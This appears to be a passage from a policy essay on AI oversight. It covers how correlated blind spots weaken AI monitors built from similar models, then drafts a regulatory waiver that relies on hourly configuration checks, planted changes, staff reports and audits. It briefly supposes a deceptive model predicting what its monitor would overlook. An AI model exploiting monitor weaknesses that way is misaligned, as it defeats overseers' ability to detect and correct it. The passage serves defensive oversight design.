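A permission could guard against this by requiring that the AI's reasoning stay readable. The company would regularly test the monitor on planted cheating, with and without access to the reasoning. If the monitor did about as well without it, the reasoning would no longer be helping and the permission would lapse. The test depends on the planted cases resembling real ones, which is hard to ensure for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

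### A monitor made of the same stuff

An AI monitor may be closely related to the model it watches and share much of its training data, unlike a track geometry system, which has nothing in common with the rail it measures. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, who says staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another copy produced.

Two reviewers help most when they miss different things. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% do. A deceptive model might also be good at predicting what its monitor would overlook.

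People share blind spots too, particularly if they trained together or work for the same boss, so a human auditor isn't automatically independent. Using a model from a different developer would help somewhat, though rival companies train on much of the same public text. Ordinary software is more reliable wherever the check allows it. For example, a program that compares two files doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, and its result can't be changed by persuasion.

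### A draft waiver for configuration changes

These objections are weakest for checking whether a deployed model's settings have changed since an auditor approved them. No rule yet requires a separate human review of those settings, so this draft assumes a future rule requiring an auditor to review them every quarter. The Illinois legislature would have to create both that duty and the power to waive it.

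1. **Scope.** The waiver covers one named model that customers use. It applies to the file of weights, the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model may use and the rules that send requests to one model or another. It doesn't cover internal models or training.
2. **Relief.** The company may skip three of the four quarterly reviews of these settings. The full annual audit continues.
3. **Start.** The auditor first completes two quarterly reviews with the monitor running alongside. The relief begins only when the agency confirms in writing that it has the full results.
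4. **Monitor.** The auditor, not the company, runs ordinary software that compares the live settings with the approved ones every hour. It sends each result to storage that the company's staff and AI agents can't alter.
5. **Review of changes.** The auditor and the agency agree in advance which changes are material. A qualified person reviews each material change within 24 hours, and a doubtful one counts as material.
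6. **Trigger.** Quarterly reviews resume, beginning with one within ten working days, if the monitor finds a material change that nobody approved, if more than seven hours in a month have no reading, or if the monitor misses two or more planted changes in a quarter. After an unapproved change, the company must also restore the last approved settings within 24 hours. The relief returns after two clean reviews.
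7. **Back-check.** Each quarter the auditor plants 20 harmless changes without warning the people who operate the system. Each month it sends the public product a fixed set of requests, disguised as ordinary traffic, and compares the answers with those of the approved version. Each year the agency picks 45 approved changes at random and asks whoever approved each one to explain it without AI help.
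8. **Staff reports.** Anyone who can see or change the settings, including contractors, may report anonymously to the auditor or the agency. A confirmed report of an unrecorded change has the same effect as a finding by the monitor.
9. **Expiry.** The waiver ends after one year unless the agency renews it. It ends sooner if the company changes how it runs the model so much that the comparison no longer works. The agency may pause it at any time and must give written reasons.

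This arrangement should catch the fault it targets far more reliably than the quarterly review. Suppose someone loosens a filter without approval and restores it ten days later. A reviewer who checks the settings on one day each quarter has an 11% chance of seeing the change. She might find it in the company's change log, but someone who skips the approval may also skip the log. An hourly comparison that works properly would almost certainly catch the change.

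Under the waiver, the regulator would lose whatever a human reviewer might notice outside the five listed items. A reviewer might learn in conversation, for example, that engineers had connected the model to a new database through a route that the settings don't record. The annual audit and the staff channel would have to catch such things, and both could miss them.

The limit of two missed plants allows for a good monitor missing one by chance. A monitor that catches 99% of changes would miss two or more of the 20 planted changes in less than 2% of quarters, while one that catches 90% would do so in about 60%. The seven-hour limit on outages, about 1% of a month, discourages a company from staging an outage to avoid being monitored. A certified backup could cover outages, as it can at a power station.

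The monitor can't detect whether an approved change was a good idea. A company could loosen its filters with every required signature, and the software would record no violations. The agency samples approvals each year to catch such changes. If 5% of approvals are bad, a sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Asking approvers to explain the changes, as in the comprehension audit, would reveal a manager who approves whatever an AI assistant recommends.

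The staff channel goes further than the Illinois Act. The Act requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously and to provide monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. But those protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who edits filter settings may not qualify, even though she is the person most likely to know about a change that bypassed the monitor. Illinois's general whistleblower law may protect her, but it doesn't give her this channel.

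The savings would be modest. If a quarterly review takes two auditors two weeks, skipping three reviews a year saves 12 weeks of work. The agency's 45 two-hour interviews would use more than two of those weeks, and the planted changes and alerts would take more. A company might want the waiver mainly because its engineers would be interrupted less. A regulator might want it mainly because it would hear about an unapproved change within a day instead of at the next review.

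One year is short compared with the railways' five, but a developer may release several new models in that time. A year is also long enough to give the agency the evidence it needs to decide on renewal. If the monitor catches all 80 changes planted over four quarters, its true detection rate is very probably above 96%, at least for changes like those.
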